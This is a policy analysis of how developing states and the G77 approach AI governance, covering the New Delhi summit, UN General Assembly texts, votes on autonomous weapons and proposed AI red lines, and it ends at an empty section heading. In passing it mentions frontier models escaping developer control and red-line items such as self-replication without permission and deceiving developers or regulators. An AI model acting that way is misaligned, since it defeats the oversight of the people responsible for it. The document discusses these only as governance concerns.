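Thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and India's Sarvam AI, signed a separate set of voluntary commitments. They agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems, which could help governments see how AI is affecting jobs, and to improve testing in languages and cultures that developers have neglected. The New Delhi commitments contain nothing like the promise companies made at Seoul to manage severe dangers from their models, though testing in more languages could expose the weaker safeguards outside English.

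### How many countries signed

Reports of how many countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration range from 81 to 92, partly because governments kept joining after the summit. The figure of 81 comes from a headline in The Pioneer, but the article itself gives 88 countries and organisations. On 21 February India's IT minister announced 86 countries and two organisations, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Three days later, IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had also joined, and Colombia joined after that.

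The ministry's list now has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming in poor countries. Singh and colleagues report 92 countries plus the two organisations, which counts the organisations twice.

Nigeria and South Africa signed in Paris but are not on the New Delhi list, and neither is Türkiye, which signed at Bletchley and Seoul. The New Delhi declaration is a poor guide to African opinion because 12 of Africa's 54 countries endorsed it and the others did not necessarily object. Some ministries may just not have answered in time.

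### Praise and criticism

Singh and colleagues thought the summit had proved that a developing country could set the terms of a major technology negotiation. They credited India with asking how to keep AI rules from entrenching the present concentration of capability, a question they thought earlier hosts had neglected. The summit's rhetoric did raise this question, but the declaration does not address it. In *New Delhi Architectures a 'Global South' Blueprint for Sovereign AI*, Shrivastav (2026) went further and saw a growing consensus among developing nations that the main risk of AI is a missed opportunity rather than superintelligence.

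Other African and Southern observers were less pleased. Lillian Nalwoga, writing for the African digital-policy group CIPESA, called the summit a missed opportunity and, in *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), pointed to a stark gap in African representation, even though Africans had joined the preparatory working groups. Alanoca and Okolo reported that civil-society groups had no place in the main discussions on the day the technology executives spoke. The dates also clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan.

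Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) found that "sovereignty" and "AI for all" dominated the main speeches, but speakers meant very different things by sovereignty. Kratsios told governments to build on the best technology available, which he took to be American. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, replied in effect that every government and hospital needed to control the off switch. Mensch sells an alternative to American models, but Washington's order in June gave his warning considerable support.

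Among Northern safety advocates, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the company commitments as a possible first step towards binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, was more critical, saying that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control more urgently than ever, yet none of it reached the official outcome. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, quotes both men and notes that the summit often felt like a trade fair. She reports that India expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years, so the government had good reason to be content with a summit of that kind.

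### Safety research from the Global South

On 20 February, before the governments had published their declaration, research groups from India, Africa and Brazil launched their own AI safety research network. Its founders include Digital Futures Lab and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras in India, the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, and ITS Rio in Brazil. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) contains a transcript of the launch.

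The network's name changed in the same way as the summit's vocabulary. IDRC, a Canadian development funder, published a programme announcing the "Global South Network on AI Safety & Evaluation", but the founders launched it as the "Global South Network for Trustworthy AI". At the launch, Abhishek Singh, who helped to lead the summit for India, said that when officials talk about safe AI, some people think they are trying to stifle innovation, which may explain the change.

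Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, called the network "timely but also late". The Global South, he said, "has always been excluded from this conversation" about safety, and Kenya was the only Global South member of the international network of government safety institutes. "Always" is too strong, since Kenya signed at Bletchley and Seoul, but Thigo was right about the meetings where governments and companies discussed testing. He also complained that researchers in developing countries lack the computing power to evaluate models and usually have to examine them from outside. He wanted regional branches, a yearly exercise in which testers try to break models, and a Global South AI safety report.

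Rachel Sibande, a Malawian who works for the Gates Foundation, gave an example of what tests in English miss. A pregnant woman in Malawi might tell a health chatbot that her waters have broken, which means she should go to a clinic. Her words in the local language translate literally as "I have thrown away water". A model that relies on that translation could miss the emergency.

The network's first five projects reflect this kind of concern. Members plan to build tests for multilingual AI, classify harms to women, advise governments on buying AI, develop better evaluation methods, and assess tools for health workers. None of the projects deals directly with biological weapons or loss of control.

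However, not everyone in the network assumes that frontier development must continue at its current pace. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Center on AI Governance, told a reporter for Devex's *Special edition* during the summit, "I don't see why the technology can't slow down."

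## How development aims entered the UN's AI texts

The UN took up development first, whereas the AI summits began with the dangers of frontier models and turned to development later. Between March 2024 and August 2025, the General Assembly adopted four main texts on civilian AI, all by consensus. All four include the goal of narrowing the gap between countries, and none of them limits frontier models. The G77's lobbying explains much of the language on access, but it is a weaker explanation for the absence of limits.

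### Two resolutions in 2024

The first text, resolution 78/265, came from the United States. American diplomats negotiated it for several months with more than 120 countries, including Russia, China and Cuba, according to PBS's *The UN adopts a resolution*. The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), the draft they submitted on 11 March 2024, lists 55 sponsors. About 20 of them were G77 members, including Brazil, Kenya and South Africa. By the time the Assembly adopted the resolution on 21 March, 123 countries, including China, had joined the United States as sponsors, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024).

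The first paragraphs after the preamble deal with access. States resolved to bridge the AI divide and called for helping developing countries with connectivity, computing power, data, skills and funding. They also agreed that the standard of safe AI should "promote, not hinder" digital transformation and equitable access to its benefits. A delegation opposed to a limit on AI capability could cite that clause.

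The resolution's language on risk is milder than the speeches that accompanied it. According to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*, the American representative spoke of existential challenges when she introduced the text. Vice President Kamala Harris mentioned "catastrophic risks to all of humanity". The resolution's list of risks covers discrimination, loss of privacy, unreliable information, accidents and "compound threats from malicious actors".

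The resolution's strictest paragraph calls on governments to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. This comes close to a ban on use, but each government decides which systems it covers. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a legal note published for the American Society of International Law, points out that the resolution creates no rules and starts no process towards a binding agreement.

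China proposed the second text, resolution 78/311, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024. It had more than 140 sponsors and American support, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. The resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2024), deals almost entirely with training, finance, technology transfer and joint research. On risk, states agreed only that badly designed or malicious AI "could pose potential risks and challenges", though they also reaffirmed the American resolution.

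Some of the resolution's wording suits China in its dispute with the United States. States called for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI and for equal opportunities to develop it. After the resolution was adopted, China's ambassador attacked a proposed American rule on investment in Chinese AI. The resolution names no country or restriction, which presumably made it easier for the United States to support.

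Both resolutions are weak on access because they call for technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", which lets a company refuse to share technology it owns. In May 2026 the Group of 77 was still asking for transfers on "concessional and preferential terms".

### The Global Digital Compact

The General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024 as an annex to a longer declaration, the Pact for the Future. All member states negotiated it, so it has no list of sponsors. It is a political commitment rather than a treaty, and it passed by consensus, as Schoemaker (2026) notes in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*. According to the South Centre's *Statement of the Group of 77 and China*, Uganda's prime minister spoke for the Group at the adoption.

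The Compact committed states to set up the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel, which would assess AI's impacts, risks and opportunities. On access, states asked the Secretary-General to propose voluntary ways of financing capacity-building, and the Group has cited his report repeatedly since.

The first draft of the Compact already included both bodies, according to CADE's *Zero Draft for the Global Digital Compact made available*. The draft proposed an annual dialogue, whereas the final version only placed the Dialogue "in the margins" of existing UN meetings and did not set how often it would meet. The detailed design of the two bodies was left to a further negotiation in 2025.

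### Eight months of bargaining over resolution 79/325

Costa Rica and Spain led that negotiation. Iraq chaired the G77 and delivered its statements, while Kenya negotiated on the group's behalf. Eight months before the talks opened, Kenya had signed the Seoul ministers' promise to identify thresholds for severe AI risks. Most of the G77 members its diplomats had to represent in New York had made no such promise.

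The Group of 77 wanted an ambitious panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. In February 2025 the Group asked for annual reports on "AI capabilities, risks, and policy gaps" and for special reports on new trends. It suggested five topics under opportunities, two under governance and only one under risks, "potential risks of emerging systems", though a study of that topic would have had to cover frontier models.

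In March the Group of 77 added that both bodies should keep their focus on sustainable development. Its demands can be compared with the final text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025):

| What the G77 asked for in early 2025 | What the Assembly adopted in August 2025 |
|---|---|
| A panel under a plenary of governments | 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity |
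| No selection committee | The Secretary-General recommends the experts and the Assembly appoints them |
| Power to commission new studies | Synthesis of existing research |
| Annual reports, quarterly digests and special reports | One annual report, with thematic briefs |
| Fellowships or training through the Panel | A request that UN agencies consider the Panel's work when they help countries build capacity |
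| A separate track for governments to discuss regulation and standards | One Dialogue with a governmental segment |
| Policy recommendations or shared frameworks | A summary by the co-chairs, then consultations on "common understandings" |
| No high-level review | The Assembly may decide the future of both bodies in its session of 2027–28 |

The Group lost on most of its plans for the two institutions but did much better on capacity-building. The second revision of the draft, which the UN (2025) published in June, listed only "capacity gaps" as a topic for the Dialogue. The Group announced that it could not support the draft, according to *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), an article by the human-rights organisation Global Partners Digital (GPD).

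In the third revision, which the UN (2025) also dates to June, the drafters expanded those two words into a clause on access to AI applications and on high-performance computing in developing countries. They also added open-source AI as a topic and a paragraph asking UN agencies to help countries build capacity. The adopted resolution kept all of these changes. This is the clearest case of the Group getting its demands into a UN text on AI, and it seems to have succeeded by refusing to support a draft.

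The parts most relevant to frontier AI shrank over the same months. The UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which summarised the first consultations in February, would have had the Panel do horizon scanning and give early warnings about rapidly evolving AI. The first full draft, from March, still included assessments of AI's "capabilities", as quoted by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025). By June the text no longer included early warnings or the word "capabilities". The Panel can still write about dangerous capabilities, as it did in July 2026, but nobody has told it to issue warnings between annual reports.

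The Panel's duty to warn shrank while the passages on capacity grew, but the G77's published statements suggest that the Group was not responsible for the weaker duty. It had asked for reports on capabilities and wanted them more often than the Assembly eventually allowed. However, it also wanted governments to have authority over the scientists. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, and a similar procedure for AI might have softened any warning that a powerful member disliked.

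The Dialogue's outcome also became weaker with each draft. The second revision promised a "substantive chapter on AI governance" in the 2027 review of the Compact. The third proposed a separate Assembly resolution on the subject, and the fourth, which the UN (2025) dates to 17 July, replaced it with negotiations on a declaration. The final text provides only for consultations to agree on "common understandings". States could have put red lines in a chapter, a resolution or a declaration.

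This was another loss for the Group of 77, which had listed "a clear outcome for the dialogue" among its priorities when the Assembly adopted the resolution. Global Partners Digital, by contrast, had urged negotiators to avoid purely state-negotiated outcomes because it feared that governments would exclude everyone else. The fear is reasonable, but states would have to negotiate any binding limit on AI.

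According to the UN General Assembly record, the Assembly's president submitted the final draft, so the resolution has no national sponsor. The Assembly adopted it by consensus on 26 August 2025. According to the UN account of the meeting, Iraq warned that the Group's flexibility did not mean it had compromised on its priorities, while Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the Panel's scientific independence. The resolution requires very little of governments. The Secretariat must support both bodies from existing resources, and any money for developing countries' travel is voluntary.

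The consensus ended in February 2026, when one or more delegations insisted that the Assembly vote on the appointment of the Panel's members. The Group of 77 backed the Secretary-General's list and regretted that a vote was held.

### The exclusion of military AI

None of the four texts covers military AI. The two resolutions of 2024 apply only to AI "in the non-military domain", and the second revision in 2025 described the Compact in the same way. The third revision applied the exclusion to the resolution itself, and the fourth also applied it to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue. The adopted text keeps this broader exclusion.

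Developing states that want a treaty on autonomous weapons therefore have to pursue it elsewhere in the UN. Global Partners Digital objected that the exclusion might also remove systems with both civilian and military uses, such as surveillance tools, from the discussion.

The exclusion still allows discussion of frontier AI, because a company's model that escapes its developer's control, or helps a private group make a biological weapon, is not a military system. The Dialogue's topics include "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and "robust human oversight", and a delegation could propose a red line under either heading.

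### The Group's statement in Geneva

More than 3,000 people, including over 60 ministers, attended the first Dialogue in July 2026, according to CADE. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The discussions had four themes: AI's opportunities and implications, the AI divide, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight.

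The Group of 77 made four requests in its statement. It wanted capacity-building to become a permanent part of international cooperation and to strengthen universities and regulators as well as train individuals. It wanted governments to put the Secretary-General's financing options into practice. It also wanted the Dialogue to help countries find partners and expertise as well as exchange views, and the Panel, the Dialogue and the UN's agencies to work together more closely. Financing was the Group's main demand, but the options are voluntary, so putting them into practice would not oblige any rich country to pay.

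The Group addressed safety near the end, recognising the importance of "safe, secure, trustworthy" AI and calling transparency, human oversight and safeguards against bias essential. It added that these principles "must be accompanied by concrete support" so that every country can put them into practice. This condition is sensible for rules that each government must enforce at home, because a country without a regulator cannot audit a hospital's software. It has less force for a limit on frontier training, because OpenAI could comply without Malawi first receiving support.

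The statement welcomes the Panel's first report as confirmation of developing countries' concerns and cites its findings on the concentration of computing power and skills. It leaves out the Panel's warning that developers lack reliable ways to control highly autonomous systems, and it does not mention frontier models, loss of control, bans or red lines.

The Group of 77 had been bolder in the preparatory meetings. In April it asked for time to discuss the accountability of technology companies, the water and energy that data centres use, and "unilateral coercive measures", the UN's usual term for sanctions imposed by one country or a few. On 8 May it said that voluntary approaches alone were "insufficient to address systemic risks". The surrounding passage concerns bias, surveillance and manipulation, so the Group was probably not thinking of AI escaping human control. Supporters of binding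 rules could still have quoted the sentence, but the Group did not repeat it in July.

The May statements also contain the best evidence that the Group resists some kinds of limit. The Group warned that measures restricting the flow of technology could widen the AI divide and "must be carefully examined". Five days later it rejected any single model of AI governance and objected to standards that many countries lack the capacity to implement. A ceiling enforced through chip export controls would run into the Group's concern about restricting technology, but a ban on social scoring would not, and it would fit the Group's demand for accountable companies fairly well.

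### Statements outside the Group

The South Centre, which does not need wording that more than 130 governments will accept, made a somewhat more demanding statement in Geneva. It wanted states to make technology transfer mandatory and to treat the data used to train AI as a sovereign resource. It also asked that developing countries help to set "safety approaches and evaluation frameworks", and that they gain institutions able to test AI systems. A government with such an institution could judge for itself whether a proposed limit was justified, though the South Centre did not propose a limit either.

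Members of the G77 can also speak for themselves. At a meeting with the Scientific Panel in June 2026, the UAE Mission to the UN (2026) endorsed the statements of the G77 and the Arab League, then raised a few points of its own. Governments usually do this, which lets them go further than the Group without breaking with it.

Members can also disagree widely. In September Pakistan came close to accepting a limit, with conditions, while Argentina rejected regulation outright, so the two governments seem unlikely to agree on any text about frontier limits.

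Some Southern civil-society groups wanted much more than the Group did. Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta of India's Digital Futures Lab criticised the Dialogue's assumption that more access to AI is always desirable. In an article for the Global Network Initiative, they called for mandatory disclosures and "enforceable red lines" for frontier companies and governments.

### Red lines and the co-chairs' summary

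The co-chairs found four areas of "emerging convergence" in Geneva. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page by the UN's office for digital technologies, sets them out:

- AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
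- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a suitable place to bring them together.

Red lines are not among the four points. Opportunities, divides and human rights each got their own point, but safe and trustworthy AI, which was also a theme of the meeting, did not. This is not surprising, since governments were the only group to put capacity-building first in the consultations before the meeting.

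Several participants asked for red lines. Secretary-General António Guterres made them one of his four priorities, alongside safety, capacity and transparency, according to the IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings. eTrade for all, a UN-led development partnership, reported that panellists wanted human-rights principles turned into concrete obligations and red lines. Guterres also asked for guaranteed access for developing countries, so he evidently saw no conflict between red lines and access.

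The most detailed request came from civil society. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, groups wanted the summary to include prohibitions on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design and lethal uses of AI. They also named AI that worsens chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. They cited the 2024 American resolution in support. The military exclusion would have made lethal uses difficult to include, but the other proposals fall within the Dialogue's mandate.

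Even a red line in the summary would not have committed any government to anything, and the passages on computing power and investment do not either. The summary records what the two co-chairs, both ambassadors, heard. Under resolution 79/325 they write it themselves, and governments do not negotiate it line by line or vote on it.

### How the Group forms a position

The G77 works by consensus. Members exchange drafts until nobody objects, and they usually drop a disputed point or make it vaguer. In its March 2025 statement, for example, the Group was "still having internal discussions" about which UN office should serve the Panel, so it told the other negotiators only what its members had agreed, which was that the UN Secretariat would provide support.

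This filter is severe even when each member is unlikely to object. Suppose a coalition has 130 members that decide independently, and each has a 1 percent chance of objecting to a proposal. The chance that nobody objects is 0.99^130, or about 27 percent. If each member's chance of objecting is 3 percent, that falls to about 2 percent. On average, about 126 of the 130 governments would then accept the proposal, yet the coalition would almost always take no position on it.

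Agreement is easier than the calculation implies because diplomats do not decide independently. Small states follow their regional neighbours, and a government may drop an objection in exchange for something else. However, a large member such as India can block a text more easily than a small one can.

The Group can easily agree to ask for access. It can list computing power for Bangladesh and finance for Nigeria without either country losing anything, so the list grows until it covers nearly everyone's needs. A ceiling on frontier training is harder to agree on, because it would have almost no effect on Belize but could set India or the United Arab Emirates back a great deal.

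Working by consensus also discourages the Group from criticizing its partners. In May the Group complained that the countries and companies controlling AI were "mainly from the North", even though China, which joins in the Group's statements, is the industry's second power.

Many members depend on the Group's common position. In April the Group asked the co-chairs not to hold sessions at the same time, because many of its delegations are small. A delegation that can attend only one meeting at a time benefits greatly from a statement made on behalf of more than 130 governments. However, any concerns its own minister has about frontier AI may never be recorded.

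The Group's silence is therefore weak evidence that developing states oppose limits, and somewhat better evidence of their priorities. The Group raised sanctions, data centres' water use and the loss of languages, but none of its statements on the Dialogue mentioned catastrophic risk, even vaguely. If many members had pressed hard for a mention, the Group could probably have agreed on a compromise such as "taking note of proposals". Most members seem to have wanted other things more.

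The United States, which rejects global governance of AI, can object to a UN-wide consensus text as easily as any G77 member can, and so can Russia or China. When a limit disappears between drafts, the published versions show that it was removed but not which government objected. Recorded votes are better evidence of what individual states think, and the General Assembly has held several on autonomous weapons.

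### What New York may decide in May 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, alongside the UN's annual forum on science and technology for development. It will again have one co-chair from a developing country and one from a developed country. Unlike the co-chairs in Geneva, they must hold consultations among governments to reach common understandings on "priority areas" for international AI governance.

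The phrase leaves some room for frontier AI. Governments could name loss of control as a priority area without agreeing on any limit, and a later negotiation could build on that. They could equally choose capacity-building, child safety and compatible national rules, which would follow the Geneva summary closely and which few would object to.

Whatever they agree will feed into the high-level review of the Compact. Tanner and colleagues expect the review to coincide with the Dialogue, but the resolution places it in the Assembly's eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. Schoemaker, who works at the United Nations University, thinks the decision about the review's scope may matter more than any vote. A narrow review would only check progress on the Compact's existing paragraphs, while a broad one could also examine the arrangements that other groups of states have made outside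 the UN.

The review may also determine whether the Dialogue continues, because the resolution schedules only the Geneva and New York meetings. The G77 opposed such a review in 2025 and wanted both bodies to be permanent. It now needs other governments' agreement to keep the Dialogue going. Supporters of frontier limits could offer that agreement in return for stronger language on safety, though they would still have to persuade the United States.

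In November 2026, Guterres appealed for a global framework within a year. That deadline falls during the same Assembly session as the review, but he will not be in office to press for the framework, because a new Secretary-General takes over on 1 January 2027.

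## Prohibitions that developing states support

The UN General Assembly has voted every year since 2023 on resolutions about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input, and most developing states have voted yes each time. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 130 states that want a legally binding agreement on these weapons. Only about 60 UN members are outside the G77 group of developing states, so more than half of the 130 must be developing states. The agreement they want would be far stricter than anything in the UN's texts on civilian AI.

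### Three regional declarations

In 2013 Pakistan became the first government to call for a ban on autonomous weapons. By 2020, 30 countries had done so, and 27 of them were developing countries other than China. China also called for a ban, but only on the use of such weapons and not on their development. Austria and the Holy See were the only European states among the 30.

Governments then began to organise by region. More than 30 Latin American and Caribbean countries backed a treaty at a meeting in Belén, Costa Rica, in February 2023, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). Their communiqué called for urgent negotiations on an instrument with both prohibitions and regulations. The Caribbean states of CARICOM adopted their own declaration in Port of Spain that September. Members of ECOWAS, the West African bloc, followed in Freetown in April 2024.

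Most supporters want to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. They would ban weapons that people cannot control well enough to comply with the laws of war, and often also weapons designed to attack people. The restrictions would, for instance, limit where and for how long a weapon may operate. A ship's automatic defence against incoming missiles would probably remain legal.

The main talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose parties decide by consensus. Brazil spoke there for 42 countries in September 2025 and for 47 a year later, each time saying that a draft text was good enough to start negotiations. The African Group took the same view. By September 2026, 76 states had endorsed the draft as a basis for negotiation, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties.

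Automated Decision Research is the research arm of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, so it has an interest in a high total. Its count of 130 also draws on statements made over many years. The 76 are better evidence because those governments endorsed an actual text within about a year.

Developing states also put real effort into these talks. Pakistan and Brazil were among the five countries that spoke at least ten times at the March 2026 session, along with Russia, Austria and the United States. Cuba, Mexico, Colombia and Panama each spoke at least five times.

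### The General Assembly votes

Only members of the CCW can take part in its decisions, and about a third of the world's states do not belong. The General Assembly includes everyone, and its votes show where individual governments stand:

| Assembly vote | For | Against | Abstained | Opponents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
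| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Russia, the United States and four others |

In October 2026, 163 states backed that year's resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

The 2024 vote shows the Global South's position most clearly. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre names all 18 states that opposed the resolution or abstained, and only seven of them were G77 members. North Korea voted against it, while Fiji, India, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained. Every other G77 member that took part voted yes. China also abstained, as it had the year before.

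Several European states also abstained in 2024, including Poland, Romania, Ukraine and the three Baltic countries. All are close to Russia and may want the weapons for their own defence. A state's expected need for the weapons predicts these votes better than its wealth does. Human Rights Watch noted that China, India, Iran, Israel and Türkiye, none of which supported the 2023 resolution, were investing heavily in military AI.

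This explanation fits Mali and Niger badly because neither has much of an arms industry. Niger voted no in committee in 2023 and then abstained in the full Assembly. Both countries had military governments that were moving closer to Russia, which probably explains their votes. A year later, neither voted no or abstained.

Voting for the UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons did not commit a state to a ban. The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and the next one set up consultations in New York open to every state. The 2025 resolution called on the CCW to finish its draft, with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. A government with doubts about a treaty could vote for all three, as the United States did for the first two.

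Some governments gave reasons that went further than the text. Egypt, for example, gave an argument for a prohibition when it explained its yes vote in 2023. It said that an algorithm must not have full control over decisions to kill or harm people, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023).

These resolutions also include the usual development agenda, in a modest form. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) mentions capacity-building and digital divides, but mainly as a way to help developing countries take part in the discussions. No state made its support for a weapons treaty conditional on receiving computing power.

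### India's different position

India was the only large developing state to vote against the 2023 resolution. It argued that the CCW was the right forum and that a second process in the Assembly would duplicate its work. It abstained in 2024. Indian diplomats have long held that existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that a binding treaty would be premature.

India can block a text on its own in the CCW but not in the Assembly. A government that wanted to keep its options open would therefore prefer the CCW, even if it also sincerely worried about duplication.

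India has two nuclear-armed rivals, a large army and a growing defence industry to consider. It has also worried, as it does about nuclear controls, that rules on autonomous weapons might widen the gap between states with advanced technology and those without it.

India's role in the CCW's November 2026 meeting to decide on a treaty is less clear. Heute's *Diese vier Staaten blockieren Killerroboter-Verbot* (2026), from an Austrian popular newspaper, named India alongside the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a republished Reuters report, named only the other three. India's record makes the Austrian account plausible, but India was evidently not the main obstacle.

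### AI in nuclear command

In 2025 Mexico and several other countries submitted a resolution to the Assembly on AI in nuclear command, control and communications systems, which leaders use to learn of an attack and to send launch orders. The resolution demanded that humans keep control and oversight of these systems until all nuclear weapons are gone.

The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the resolution by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly then adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations account of the meeting lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

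Six of those nine states have nuclear weapons, and they probably objected less to the principle than to the Assembly telling them how to run their arsenals. The United States, Britain and France had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Many of the abstaining states were presumably American allies that rely on nuclear protection.

Most of the 118 supporters have no nuclear weapons, so they would give up nothing under the rule. Pakistan has about 170 warheads and still wants rules in this area. Geo News reported that its ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, told the Security Council in November 2026 that decisions on using nuclear weapons must remain under human control. He also said that states must never use AI to target nuclear command systems.

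Shah's second rule would restrict Pakistan, but it would also give it some protection. A country with a small arsenal has to worry that an enemy might disable its command system before it can respond. India has more money and engineers to spend on AI and might acquire the ability to do this, while Pakistan may not have the ability it would be giving up.

On 4 December 2026 the 75 countries that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons similarly called for those weapons to stay under human control. Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026) reported that the nuclear powers did not attend their conference. Most of the 75 are developing states, and they have already given up nuclear weapons.

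### What Southern civil society wants to ban

Southern civil society has also asked for prohibitions on civilian AI. The Global South Alliance, a coalition of digital-rights organisations, made a written submission to the 2026 Global Dialogue in April. It asked governments to agree on definitions of AI red lines and to reach a shared understanding of how to implement moratoria on systems that pose unacceptable risks. The Alliance's papers for the Dialogue appear on the websites of two Latin American groups, Derechos Digitales and Data Privacy Brasil.

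The Alliance answered the same questionnaire in which governments put capacity-building first. It chose safe and trustworthy AI, AI's wider implications, compatible national rules, and human rights. It left out capacity-building, although it asked for money and training elsewhere in its answers. At least one large Southern coalition therefore ranked the themes quite differently from most governments.

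The Global South Alliance's *Priorities for the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* supports a moratorium on AI systems that are incompatible with international human rights law. Its two examples are AI for mass surveillance and AI that enables violence against women and gender-diverse people, such as fake intimate images made without consent. Other systems could be added under the same criterion.

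The Alliance wants these moratoria to cover every stage, from development and sale to government purchasing, use and transfer across borders. It is particularly worried about "ethics dumping", in which companies test experimental systems in countries that have no rules against them. If Brazil banned a surveillance tool but its maker could still test it in a neighbouring country, the ban would only move the harm. Countries that mostly import their AI are therefore making a practical argument for an international rule.

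In 2021 the UN's human rights office called for a ban on AI that cannot operate in line with human rights law, and for a moratorium on selling and using AI systems that seriously threaten human rights until adequate safeguards exist. In its proposal, the Alliance asks states to act on this advice.

Its examples overlap only slightly with lists drawn up by people who worry mainly about catastrophe. The table compares them with the examples in the Global Call for AI Red Lines and with the lines that the IDAIS scientists proposed in Beijing in 2024:

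| Prohibition | Global South Alliance | Global Call | IDAIS scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance | Yes | Yes | No |
| Intimate images faked without consent | Yes | No | No |
| Killing without meaningful human control | No | Yes | No |
| Delegating nuclear launch decisions | No | Yes | No |
| Helping to build weapons of mass destruction | No | Yes | Yes |
| Serious cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes |
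| Self-replication without permission | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deceiving developers or regulators | No | No | Yes |

The Alliance and the Global Call both list mass surveillance, but the Alliance's list has no items in common with the scientists' list. A "no" means only that a list does not name the item, so the Alliance may still oppose AI that helps build a biological weapon. Other civil-society groups in Geneva asked for a ban on AI that worsens such threats.

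The lists differ partly because the IDAIS scientists were thinking of future systems that might escape control, whereas the Alliance starts with people whom AI already harms. The Alliance wants the UN to move beyond a "narrow focus on 'AI safety'" and hypothetical future risks. It still uses the safety campaigners' term "red lines" and wants those lines to be enforceable.

The two camps could cooperate most easily on prohibiting mass surveillance, and they could also work together on independent testing. The Alliance wants developers to publish their test conditions, their systems' known limits, and failure rates broken down by language and gender. Much of the same testing apparatus would help a regulator check whether a model assists with cyberattacks.

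### Why these bans win support

Costa Rica, which hosted the first regional conference, abolished its army in 1948. It would give up nothing under a ban on autonomous weapons, and would gain some protection against foreign armies and perhaps against drug cartels with armed drones. Most supporters have armies, but few could build advanced autonomous weapons, so they are more likely to be attacked with such weapons than to use them. The prohibition on AI in launch decisions has the same appeal for countries without nuclear weapons. Prohibiting software that fakes pictures of women could likewise protect women in cities such as Lagos and Lima, who have no use for it themselves.

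These bans would also leave most civilian uses of AI unaffected. A hospital in San José could still buy software to read scans, and a university could still rent the best available model. In October 2026 the same UN committee that dealt with autonomous weapons adopted a Chinese resolution on the peaceful use of technology. According to Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026), the resolution defends developing countries' right to use technology peacefully and urges states to avoid restrictions that conflict with their international obligations. A government can consistently vote for both this resolution and the text on autonomous weapons.

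Diplomats can also rely on law that their countries have already accepted, so they have to negotiate the details of a ban but do not need a new theory of why the practice is wrong. Humanitarian law requires an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to call off an attack that would cause excessive civilian harm. It is doubtful that a machine can make those judgements or be held responsible for them. A ban on mass surveillance similarly rests on the right to privacy.

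A ceiling on general AI capability lacks these advantages. It might protect people in Costa Rica, but it would also forbid a capability that the country's hospitals and firms might want for harmless purposes. No existing treaty bans training a model with more than a certain number of operations, so the case for the ceiling has to depend on a forecast of what such a model would do.

### Cases that fit badly

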